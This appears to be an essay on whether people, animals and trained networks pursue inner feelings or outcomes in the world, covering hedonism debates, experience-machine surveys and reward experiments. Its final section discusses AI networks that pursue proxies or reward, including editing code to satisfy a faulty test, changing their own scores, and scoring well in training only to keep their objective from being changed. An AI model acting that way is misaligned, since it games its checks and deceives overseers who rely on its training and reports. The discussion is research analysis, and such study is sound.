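Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, approves of Sober and Wilson's decision to concentrate on parents. Biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that lowers an animal's fitness and raises another's, and they disagree about how often it evolves. Parental care usually raises the parent's fitness, so Sober and Wilson could ask about parents' motives without settling that dispute.

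Sober and Wilson compare three designs for a parent's motives. The parent could have an ultimate desire for its child to do well. It could instead want only pleasure and relief from pain, but feel good when the child thrives and bad when it suffers. The third design has both kinds of motive. Sober and Wilson judge the designs by whether ancestors could have had them, how reliably they produce care, and how much energy they use. They see little difference on the first test, since every design uses beliefs and desires, or in energy, since wanting a child to be well should take no more calories than wanting to feel well. Their case for altruism therefore depends on reliability.

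The hedonistic design has an extra link, because a parent that believes its child is ill must also feel bad about it. Sober and Wilson argue that this link will sometimes fail. The feeling must also be strong enough that the pleasure of a thriving child outweighs that of chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that selection has solved both problems elsewhere. Fear also depends on a link between belief and feeling, and it must be much stronger for a tiger on the path than for the risk of stubbing a toe. Edouard Machery adds that altruists need careful design too, because they have several ultimate desires and the one for the child's welfare must usually be the strongest.

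Sober and Wilson also argue that having two motives for an action is better than having one. Suppose a parent notices 95 per cent of the occasions when its child needs help, and either motive alone then produces help 90 per cent of the time. With one motive, the child gets help on 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent of occasions. With both, if they fail independently, it gets help on 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 94 per cent. The improvement would be smaller if things such as exhaustion tended to disable both motives, and a second motive makes no difference when the parent hasn't noticed the problem.

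Stich accepts that backups improve reliability, but points out that they also have drawbacks and that evolved organisms often lack them. People, for example, have only one heart and one liver. Sober and Wilson don't show that the benefits of a second motive would outweigh its drawbacks, and without some estimate of those drawbacks we can't tell which design selection would favor.

### The belief that helping brings relief

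Stich takes the remaining argument more seriously. A parent that helps its child only to feel better must believe that helping will make it feel better. If it sits up for several nights with a feverish child and feels worse each morning, it may learn from the experience and become less inclined to help. Sober and Wilson conclude that a hedonistic parent would be reliable only if it suffered from an "unalterable illusion". Stich notes that the parent might instead decide it had chosen the wrong remedy, but he agrees that a belief on which a child's life depends should not be so easy to lose. Robson and Samuelson's pleasure-seeking forager had a similar weakness, because it chose well only as long as it misjudged its future feelings.

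However, selection might have produced such an illusion. Stich describes belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that resist revision and are usually closed to introspection. On Noam Chomsky's account, the rules of grammar in a speaker's head are an example. A linguist with a mistaken theory of those rules still speaks normally. Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke similarly argue that infants have innate assumptions about physical objects, which continue to affect people's judgements after they have learned better theories. If the assumption that helping brings relief were also sub-doxastic, a hedonistic parent could be as dependable as an altruistic one.

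Stich's objection is strongest when the fixed assumption is about future pain. Stich distinguishes a parent that feels bad now and expects relief if it helps from one that expects to feel bad later if it doesn't help. The first could keep its assumption and still discover that walking out of earshot brings relief sooner. The second would see no such alternative, because it assumes that doing anything other than helping leads to pain.

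Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, replies that Stich has narrowed the difference in reliability but not removed it. The hedonistic parent needs an ultimate desire for pleasure, a fixed assumption and an instrumental desire to help, while the altruist needs only an ultimate desire to help. A mutation could stop the assumption from developing. Even a small difference in reliability can matter over many generations, but nobody has measured one here. A design with more parts also isn't always less reliable, especially if some of the parts already exist for other purposes.

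Armin Schulz reassessed the dispute in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. Garson cites this work when suggesting that the evolutionary argument, combined with evidence from neuroscience and social psychology, can help make a convincing case for altruism. Stich later suggested in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (Stich, 2013) that the search for an evolutionary explanation may be premature, since it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists.

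Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out that parents are hedonists. Sober and Wilson's argument still gives some reason to expect an ultimate concern for children, because caring for a child often goes unrewarded for long periods. It gives much less reason to expect an ultimate desire for honey. A forager that wants only a pleasant taste gets it within seconds almost every time it eats honey, so experience would seldom undermine its belief that honey is worth seeking. Selection could therefore have favoured an external aim in parental care without favouring either honey or its taste as the forager's ultimate aim.

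### Wanting pleasure and keeping a desire because of pleasure

Garson thinks participants in the debate have confused two ways in which pleasure could control what people want. According to inferential hedonism, people ultimately want only to gain pleasure and avoid pain, and they want other things because they believe those things will help them do so. Sober and Wilson attack this view. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including the welfare of others, but a desire lasts only if it is associated with pleasure, whether or not the person believes it is.

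Suppose a forager likes bringing honey home to her children. On the inferential view, she has worked out that their delight will please her. On the reinforcement view, she wants them to have the honey, and she would gradually stop wanting this if neither the thought nor the result gave her any pleasure. Garson counts the pleasure of imagining success because some desires last without ever being satisfied. A monk, for example, may want sex all his life. Someone may also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that actually taking it would be unpleasant.

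The distinction reconciles Bentham, who said that pleasure and pain govern people, with Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop who argued that we could get no pleasure from food or friendship unless we already wanted those things themselves. Pleasure could control which desires survive, as Bentham's wording suggests, even though most desires are for other things, as Butler thought.

Garson supports the reinforcement view with Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain connect an animal's goals to its bodily needs. The theory would explain why rats that had been ill after drinking sucrose had to taste it again before they lost interest in it. But Garson accepts that an inferential hedonist could explain this too, so his case depends on other reasons for rejecting inferential hedonism. The reinforcement view would also face a problem if a single brain process both caused pleasure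 and strengthened desires, without the pleasure helping to strengthen them.

Garson argues that Sober and Wilson's argument can't easily be turned against reinforcement hedonism. Sober and Wilson assumed that altruism and hedonism use the same machinery and differ only in the content of desires, so both would need about the same resources. But reinforcement hedonism is a theory of the machinery, and nobody knows what resources the alternatives would need. It does have one of the weaknesses Sober and Wilson identified, because a parent that got no pleasure from caring, even in imagination, would eventually stop wanting to care.

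### Pleasure as an estimate of value

Carruthers also asks what pleasure itself represents. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant side of a feeling its valence. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward treat valence as a command about its own experience, either "more of me!" or "less of me!". Carruthers points out that if valence also lies behind every decision, this theory leads to a form of hedonism in which people make all their decisions to get certain experiences.

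On Carruthers's own theory, valence represents how good or bad something is for a creature's survival and reproduction, and the creature doesn't need a concept of fitness for this. Carruthers compares valence to an impression of number, which lets an animal notice that one bush has more berries than another without counting.

When the forager imagines a meal of honey, its brain responds with some pleasure, which becomes part of how it represents the meal. The same happens with berries, and the forager chooses whichever option seems better. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, describes a desire as a representation of an action or outcome that includes pleasure. The forager feels the pleasure while deciding, in response to the imagined honey, and doesn't have to predict how it will feel later. In terms of utility functions, the pleasure is the number and the honey is the outcome that receives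 it. A forager can rank every option by pleasure and still have a utility function over things in the world.

Carruthers offers several arguments for this theory over the command theory. Learning is easier to explain, because when an apple tastes better than expected, the brain can simply raise the value it stores for apples. People also stare at gruesome accidents, although a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. And valence signals appear in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex, not in the areas that prepare movements, where Carruthers would expect to find commands. The last argument is open to question because Hayden and Niv dispute that the orbitofrontal cortex encodes value at all. The argument from accidents is stronger, though curiosity might overcome a command to look away.

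The theory also depends on the view that a state's function determines what it represents. Carruthers uses Shea's account to argue that pleasure represents adaptive value, because carrying information about that value explains pleasure's role in choice and learning. If so, the pleasure of tasting a sweetener misrepresents its adaptive value, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. Someone who rejects theories like Shea's can accept everything Carruthers reports about the brain and still deny that the pleasure is inaccurate.

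Even if Carruthers is right, some people may sometimes aim at pleasure. A forager that can think about its own sensations could imagine the taste of honey apart from the honey, find the idea pleasant and pursue the taste.

### Facts and the meaning of "aim"

Millikan and Pietroski can agree about the kimu's brain, its history and its choice at the red flag, and still disagree about whether it aims at safety or at red. No observation of the kimu would settle this, because they disagree about what determines what an aim is about. To find the domain of a utility function, we need a sense of "aim" that lets us predict choices in new situations, and in that sense the kimu doesn't aim at safety. Millikan's sense is more useful for explaining what the brain state did for the kimu's ancestors.

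It is a question of fact whether parents have a fixed assumption that neglect will make them feel bad. If they do, whether their desire to help is instrumental depends partly on how the term is defined. Stich calls the desire instrumental because it depends on another desire, but nothing these parents could learn would make them stop wanting to help. Whether reinforcement hedonism counts as hedonism is also a matter of definition. Garson keeps the name because desires would still depend on pleasure, but someone whose ultimate desire is for a child's welfare has an external aim whatever the theory is called.

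It is a factual question whether parents would keep helping if they learned that helping brought them no relief, or that leaving brought relief sooner. It is also a factual question whether desires fade when pleasure no longer accompanies them and, if so, whether the loss of pleasure causes this.

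## Experiments on whether people and animals pursue feelings

A decisive test of whether an agent values an inner state or an outer outcome must let the agent choose one without the other, and the agent must understand the choice. To test whether a parent helps a sick child only for relief, for example, an experimenter would have to offer one option in which the parent feels relief but the child stays sick, and another in which the child recovers but the parent feels no relief. A parent who thought the first option would also cure the child might choose it for the child's sake.

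Few experiments give subjects a real choice and also ensure that they understand what each option would produce. People can understand almost any offer, but researchers have mostly asked them about hypothetical ones. Rats make real choices, but researchers have no way to tell them that a lever produces only a feeling.

### The experience machine

The best-known imaginary offer comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). A machine could give you any experience you wanted by stimulating your brain. You would float in a tank while believing that you were making friends or working on a great novel. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version in which he removes some obvious reasons for refusing. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody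 has to stay out to help others, and users forget that they ever entered.

Philosophers mostly use the experience machine to argue about well-being, which is a different question from what people aim at. A mother might agree that she would be better off in the machine and still refuse to enter because she cares about her children. But the thought experiment also tests psychological hedonism, because a person moved only by pleasure and pain should choose to enter.

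Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put Nozick's original offer to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that 71 per cent of their participants refused a shorter version of the offer.

Some of these people didn't accept the scenario as described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of the students who refused in Weijers's survey gave reasons that conflicted with the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Another 10 per cent imagined things that weren't in it. If we leave out these students, and assume that nobody who accepted made similar mistakes, about 37 of the remaining 50 students, or roughly three-quarters, still refuse. Training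 in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes, since Guido Löhr found similar problems in the answers of 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

The encyclopedia also counts moral reasons as a failure to follow the instructions. One student wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others". This complaint is fair if the question is what would be best for the student, but such answers are useful evidence of what people value. As with the two pills, a wish to avoid lasting guilt can't explain the refusal, because the machine would remove the guilt.

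A hedonist can still appeal to how people feel when they choose. The idea of abandoning one's family is distressing, and people often avoid brief distress even when doing so makes them much worse off later, as when they put off going to the dentist. This may explain some refusals, but the hedonist also has to explain why an offer of lifelong pleasure is distressing. If Carruthers is right that people compare options by how they feel when they imagine them, the distress may be how they register that they care about their families.

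### Attachment to a familiar life

People also tend to prefer things as they are, a tendency called status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested its influence in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the offer. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave each of three groups of about 24 students different information about their lives outside the program.

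| Life outside the machine | Wanted to leave |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 13 per cent |
| No description | 54 per cent |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike leaving the life they know, whether or not it is real. Discussions of this bias often compare the 13 per cent who chose reality in his prison group with the 84 per cent who did so in Weijers's survey, but the students in the prison group had another good reason to stay in the machine. The group told nothing about their real lives is a fairer comparison, although it was so small that its true figure could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. De Brigard and Weijers also surveyed different people.

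Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that the students weren't biased, since anyone who leaves the machine loses particular people and places, and it is reasonable to want to keep them. But these people and places are simulated, so the students who stayed must either have cared a good deal about how their lives felt or have thought a simulated friend was still worth keeping. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that some people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

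Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of 77 students said that Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life, 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's offer. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) attributed 16 of those points to removing distracting details from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. The last change targeted the status quo most directly, so this bias may explain only part of people's reluctance to choose the machine.

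Weijers also asked what would be best for Boris himself and told the students to ignore his family and friends. Someone could recommend the machine to Boris on those terms and still refuse it for themselves. According to Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, some people reject the machine for themselves but advise a stranger to enter. This may reflect bias, or they may want more from their own lives than well-being.

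### How much reality counts

Boris's life in the machine was much more enjoyable than his real life. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) points out that someone who values reality could still think such a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online which one Boris should choose. Seventy-three said reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

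The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises this survey because it didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. However, Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious limitation is that when the two lives are equally pleasant, even a very slight preference for reality will settle the choice. The survey therefore suggests that reality matters to most people, but doesn't show how much.

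In a 2019 talk, Weijers reported a better test of what people would give up pleasure for. In one version, 140 Americans considered a machine that offered a far more enjoyable life, including contact with improved simulations of their favourite people, and 42 per cent thought they should accept. Another 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them. Of this group, 68 per cent thought they should accept.

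Weijers infers that people don't want to lose the experience of their existing relationships. But the machine would have preserved that experience in both versions, so anyone who cared only about experience should have accepted it in the first. The extra 26 percentage points who accepted in the second seem to be people who would stay in reality for their actual friends, but not if those friends had left. The friends' decisions may also have made the machine seem safer or more sensible.

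Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes life more pleasant, and the proportion of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The pill leaves people in contact with the world, so someone who values both pleasure and real friends has much less reason to refuse it. Many people appear to value both, but the evidence for this is all answers to imaginary offers.

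### Electrodes in the brain

Researchers have observed real choices in experiments on electrical brain stimulation. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to send a current through electrodes in their brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed thousands of times an hour until they were exhausted. When Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats only a short period each day to press for food, some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for stimulation instead and starved.

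The rats were literally wireheading, since they raised a reward signal directly without getting what it normally tracks. But they could not know that the current did nothing else for them. A rat might press because the current seems to signal something nourishing, as a sweetener does. The current might also strengthen the habit of pressing without the rat aiming at any result. By contrast, the idealised agents that use Ring and Orseau's delusion box understand what the box does.

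From the 1950s onwards, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them control the current. One man, known as B-19, pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. The stimulation also caused erotic sensations, and she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She sometimes begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

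These patients knowingly chose a change in their own brains over things they otherwise cared about. The cases show that a person can pursue such a state, but they involve only a few people with serious illnesses. The woman's requests to her family also suggest that she didn't want to keep pursuing it, and it is unclear whether the patients kept pressing because it gave them pleasure.

### Wanting without liking

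Heath gave two other patients several buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain. One, a man with narcolepsy, said that one button felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and that he kept pressing it because he could never reach one. The other, a man with epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. It made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing because he hoped to recall it fully.

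In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure of getting a reward, from "wanting" (incentive salience), the pull that a reward or a sign of it exerts on an animal. The two usually occur together, but Berridge and Robinson argue that large, robust brain systems involving dopamine produce wanting, while smaller, more fragile systems that don't depend on dopamine produce liking. Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, treat learning as a third component of reward.

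Researchers judge whether a rat likes a taste by watching how it reacts. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste, and they gape and shake their heads after a disgusting one. Human infants react to tastes in similar ways. *What is the role of dopamine in reward?* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) describes rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. These rats no longer sought food or ate it unaided, but they still reacted as if they liked sugar when experimenters put it in their mouths.

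The opposite case is more relevant to the electrodes. Stimulating a rat's hypothalamus can make it eat eagerly, and Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) tested whether this happens because the food tastes better. The food didn't seem to taste better, since stimulation didn't increase the rats' signs of liking for sugar and sometimes increased their signs of disgust. Compulsive self-stimulation could work the same way. Each pulse may make the lever more attractive, so the animal presses again without having enjoyed the last pulse.

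In that case, decision utility is high while experienced utility is low or even negative. This gap has a different cause from the one in Robson and Samuelson's model, where feelings adapt to earlier results. Facial reactions are only indirect evidence of pleasure, and B-19's doctors reported that he felt euphoric, so some people may have both wanted and liked the stimulation. Still, frantic pressing doesn't show that an agent is pursuing a pleasant feeling, or any feeling at all.

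### The salt lever

If wanting were only a record of past pleasure, an animal should never want something that it has always found disgusting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with 12 rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of wanting with Berridge.)

Whenever a particular metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Another lever was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when the salt lever appeared.

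After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats, which had never been short of sodium, with two drugs that produce the signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, while their interest in the other levers didn't rise. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, more than 80 per cent of the rats also showed signs of liking.

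The rats tasted the salt in their new condition only afterwards, and they now liked it. Once their sodium levels recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the very salty solution since the test. The lever's value therefore changed in both directions without the rats first tasting the solution again.

The rats couldn't have approached the lever because it had led to pleasure before. They must have remembered that it went with a salty taste and valued that taste differently in their new condition. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes this with a formula. Leaving out later rewards, it says:

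attraction of a cue = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) represents the animal's present condition. It equals 1 when the animal is in the same condition as during learning, so its logarithm is zero and adding it leaves the learned value unchanged. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and κ rises to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the lever's attraction becomes +2. But the sugar lever didn't become more attractive, so κ must act on salt in particular, not on all wanting.

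Dopamine neurons show a similar reversal. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that these neurons fired below their usual rate when rats with enough sodium tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had earlier seen for sugar.

The salt experiment is weaker evidence about aims. Approaching the lever had no effect on whether salt arrived, so the rats may have been drawn to it without intending to get anything. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, sodium-deprived rats did not repeat an action that used to produce salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. In others, they pressed a lever that had been associated with salt. An animal can apparently be drawn to a cue before it knows that the outcome has become worth working for.

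### Depending on a state and aiming at one

The experiment helps to distinguish state-dependent from state-directed utility functions, which are easy to confuse. A utility function is state-dependent if the agent's condition affects how much it values something, and state-directed if the agent values being in a certain condition. Thirst makes water more valuable to a forager, but that doesn't mean the forager drinks to change its thirst.

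Suppose a forager is short of sodium by an amount *d*. It might value salt in proportion to its shortage:

utility = *d* × salt eaten

Or it might want its shortage to be as small as possible afterwards:

utility = −(shortage afterwards)²

If *d* is 2, eating two units of salt has a utility of 4 under the first formula. Under the second, it raises utility from −4 to 0, which is also a gain of 4. To distinguish the formulas, we could offer sodium through a drip, which would restore the forager's blood sodium without it eating anything. We could also offer a drug that stops the craving but leaves the shortage. The table shows how much the forager would gain from each, if it understood the offers and relief from the craving was also worth 4.

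| What the forager wants | Eat salt | Get sodium by drip | Take the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt to eat, because it is short of sodium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A normal level of sodium | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Relief from the craving | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the last row is an internal-state utility function, because the blood's sodium level, like nourishment, is external to the system that chooses. The rats' behaviour fits all three rows, as well as a desire for a salty taste. It shows that what they wanted depended on their bodily state, but not that they aimed to change that state.

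People sometimes aim at a feeling. Someone who skips lunch to enjoy dinner more creates a need in order to enjoy satisfying it. A person who simply valued food more when hungry would have no reason to do this.

### Behaviour that serves a set point

A rival theory puts bodily states at the centre. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, assume that the body has an ideal level, or set point, for each quantity it regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature. An animal's drive, D, measures how far its present condition, H, is from these set points. If an outcome changes the animal's condition by K, its reward is the reduction in drive:

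reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

In a simple case, drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An animal that is two units short of sodium gets a reward of 4 − 0 = 4 from two units of salt. An animal that already has enough gets 0 − 4 = −4 from the same amount, because it goes past the set point. The formula explains why the same taste can go from bad to good without the animal learning anything new about it, as long as the animal can predict the salt from the lever. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine and salt.

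Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which discounts future rewards will do best by this measure if it keeps its total discounted drive as low as possible. For any plan that ends at the set point:

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

Here γ, which must be less than 1, is the weight on each later step. Suppose a thirsty animal has a drive of 4 and a γ of 0.9. If it drinks at once, its reward is 4 and no drive remains. If it waits one step, its reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This equals 4 − (0.1 × 4), which is the starting drive minus a tenth of the drive that remained during the wait. Both plans start with the same drive, so the plan with the most reward must also be the plan with the least drive.

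An animal that wants reward and an animal that wants a stable body will therefore choose the same plans. The theorem explains how pursuing reward can serve the body, but for the same reason we can't use it to determine which of the two an animal is pursuing.

The two can differ when the animal misjudges what it has swallowed. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates K from taste and smell, because digestion is too slow to guide learning. They cite a 1969 experiment by David McFarland in which thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water. The birds switched to a new key when it delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest when it sent the same amount to the stomach through a tube. Yet water by either route made them stop drinking, and only the total amount mattered.

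The result seems to show that the birds wanted the sensation of drinking rather than the water. But birds that felt nothing when they pecked may never have learned that the key brought water, so the choice fails the test of understanding. Saccharin raises the same difficulty because, on Keramati and Gutkin's account, animals seek it when its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their need. That is a mistake about the world and not necessarily a preference for sweetness. They also cite an experiment by Jeff Beeler and colleagues in which taste without nutrition did not keep food rewarding.

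Anticipation is better evidence that animals aim at a future bodily state. Keramati and Gutkin describe rats that received a signal before daily injections of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days, the rats came to counteract the drop. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the theory of incentive salience can't explain this, because the rats had no need for warmth when the signal came. But the warming may have been a learned reflex. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals will also learn to press a lever for warmth when a signal warns of cold. If the animals did this by planning rather than from habit, it would be stronger evidence that they care about their future condition.

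Even then, the condition might be either body temperature or the feeling of warmth. Keramati and Gutkin also accept that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards without a known set point, such as company and novelty, and that animals sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. A parent that starves while feeding its offspring isn't keeping its own body near a set point.

### People and other animals

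The evidence from people counts against the view that everyone pursues only their own feelings. Many people say they would give up a much happier life to keep real relationships, and problems with the surveys explain only some of these answers. But a large minority say they would enter an experience machine even if their friends stayed outside, and some patients neglected their families to stimulate their own brains with an electrode. People's utility functions probably include both feelings and things in the world, in proportions that differ from person to person. Nobody has measured these proportions with real offers.

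The results for other animals rule out less. They show that rats can want something they have never enjoyed, and that an electrode can make rats work without clear signs of pleasure, so seeking a reward isn't the same as seeking a feeling. But no experiment described here gave an animal an informed choice between a feeling and the outcome that normally causes it. So we still don't know whether a rat short of sodium wants salt, the taste of salt or an end to its craving.

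## What trained networks come to pursue

Researchers can come close to telling an artificial neural network that a choice produces only a feeling, which they can't do with a rat pressing a lever. They can copy the network, give the copies different beliefs about what a choice leads to, and see whether the copies choose differently. They also have the training program, so they know exactly what the reward signal was.

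### How a reward changes a network

A network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the network produces an output, a program called a grader gives it a score, or reward, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The simplest method is the one that led the forager to the left-hand tree. The reward determines how far each weight moves, but the network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or contain anything that represents it.

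Suppose a small network plays a video game in which it can run left or right, and it gets a reward of 1 for touching a coin. During training, the coin is always beside the wall at the right-hand end. The network has a coin signal, which is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. It also has a wall signal, which is always 2 because the wall is large and easy to see. Its chance of running right is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where:

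d = (coin weight × coin signal) + (wall weight × wall signal)

Both weights start at zero. Whenever the network runs right and gets the coin, each weight changes as follows:

change = learning rate × reward × (1 − chance of running right) × signal

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first success adds 0.05 to the coin weight and 0.1 to the wall weight. Later changes keep the same proportion, so the weights eventually reach 1 and 2. Then d is 5, and the network runs right 99 per cent of the time. If we move the coin to the left, d falls only to 3, and the network still runs right 95 per cent of the time. The network has learned mostly to run towards the wall, even though it earned every reward by touching the coin.

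In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that an agent had learned to run right through a level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward (recounted in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The result is better evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin than of what it was pursuing. An agent that runs right from habit would behave like one that wants to reach the end of the level. An agent that wants reward might also run right if it had never learned that the reward came from the coin.

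In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a network may learn an objective that differs from the quantity used to train it. If the network also understands its situation, it may score well in training solely to prevent anyone from changing that objective.

### What the network might want

A network might, for example, write programs and earn reward when they pass a set of tests. The table shows what it would do in two unusual situations if it understood them.

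| What it pursues | Where that thing is | If one test is wrong | If it can change its score directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended task, a working program | In the world | Keeps the program correct | Leaves the score alone |
| A proxy, such as passing the tests | In the world | Writes code to satisfy the wrong test | Leaves the score alone |
| The grader's verdict | In the world | Writes code to satisfy the wrong test | Changes the score |
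| Activity inside itself that normally accompanies success | In the network | Does whatever produces the activity | Does whatever produces the activity |
| No single goal, only habits tied to contexts | Nowhere in particular | Repeats what worked on similar tasks | Probably ignores the opportunity |

The third row differs from its counterpart in animals because a forager's reward signal is an event in its brain, while a network's reward is a number in another program. A network that pursues reward therefore pursues something outside itself, like a student who wants a good mark.

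The fourth row is the internal case, in which the network values patterns of its own activity that training has tied to success, much as happiness is tied to success in people. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) call such a network a "wireheader" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, and they expect it would choose to enter an experience machine.

### Is reward the target?

In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) compares a reinforcement-learning agent to a hedonist who judges every act by the pleasure it will bring. Roff relies on a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which such an agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward over the long run.

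Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained network. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations probably concern the rubbish and the bin. Turner also argued that selecting for reward need not produce agents that want it, since natural selection favoured fitness and people don't generally aim at that. A robot that already wants a clean room even has a reason to avoid its own reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

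The writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* sets out the dispute. Some agents, such as the idealised users of the delusion box, do aim at reward, because they predict the reward from each plan and take the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the coin example.

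*Two notions of a goal* separates the learning that shapes an agent's aims from the choice of actions to achieve them. If a network's training stops when people start using it, the network from then on only chooses actions, whereas humans do both throughout their lives. Sutton and Barto's sentence describes the problem a learning algorithm has to solve, so it can be true of the algorithm but not of the resulting network.

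The coin example also shows how training could produce a desire for reward. A third signal might be positive when the network predicts that the grader will approve of running right. An untrained network has no such signal, so reward cannot strengthen it. But a language model learns about tests, marks and graders from text before its reinforcement learning begins. If it already predicts what a grader will approve of, and doing so helps it score well, training will give that prediction more influence over what it does.

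### Evolution and training compared

Turner uses evolution as a precedent, and so do some people who worry about what networks will pursue. Two examples show that a motive can outlast the conditions that favoured it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that selection favoured curiosity, status-seeking and the desire for children in at least some of our ancestors, and that these motives now lead people to live very differently. Redwood Research, in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, uses hunger as an analogy. Selection made people care a lot about getting enough food, and today most can satisfy that desire cheaply.

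Evolution and training change different things, however. Selection shapes a genome, which builds a brain with its own reward system, and that brain then learns. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, changes the policy directly. Critics of the analogy can therefore argue that training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. *Two notions of a goal* adds that people are born with very few targets, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback.

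This difference weakens the economists' explanation of why creatures have utility functions. Selection makes a forager like honey because it can't build in the right response to every situation. Gradient descent can build many separate responses into a large network, so the network may manage with habits where the forager needed a goal. Mallen and Shlegeris reply that habits fail in unfamiliar situations. If training keeps presenting new tasks, it should strengthen motives that apply to all of them.

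The learners also differ in what they know. The forager had no concept of fitness and too few children to learn what increased it, whereas a language model can have a concept of its grader and attempts enormous numbers of graded tasks. So the reasons selection didn't produce creatures that care only about offspring don't rule out networks that care about their scores. But models also learn human ideas of honesty and helpfulness early in training. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that this makes those ideas more likely to shape what models want, while accepting that a model can understand an idea without being motivated by it.

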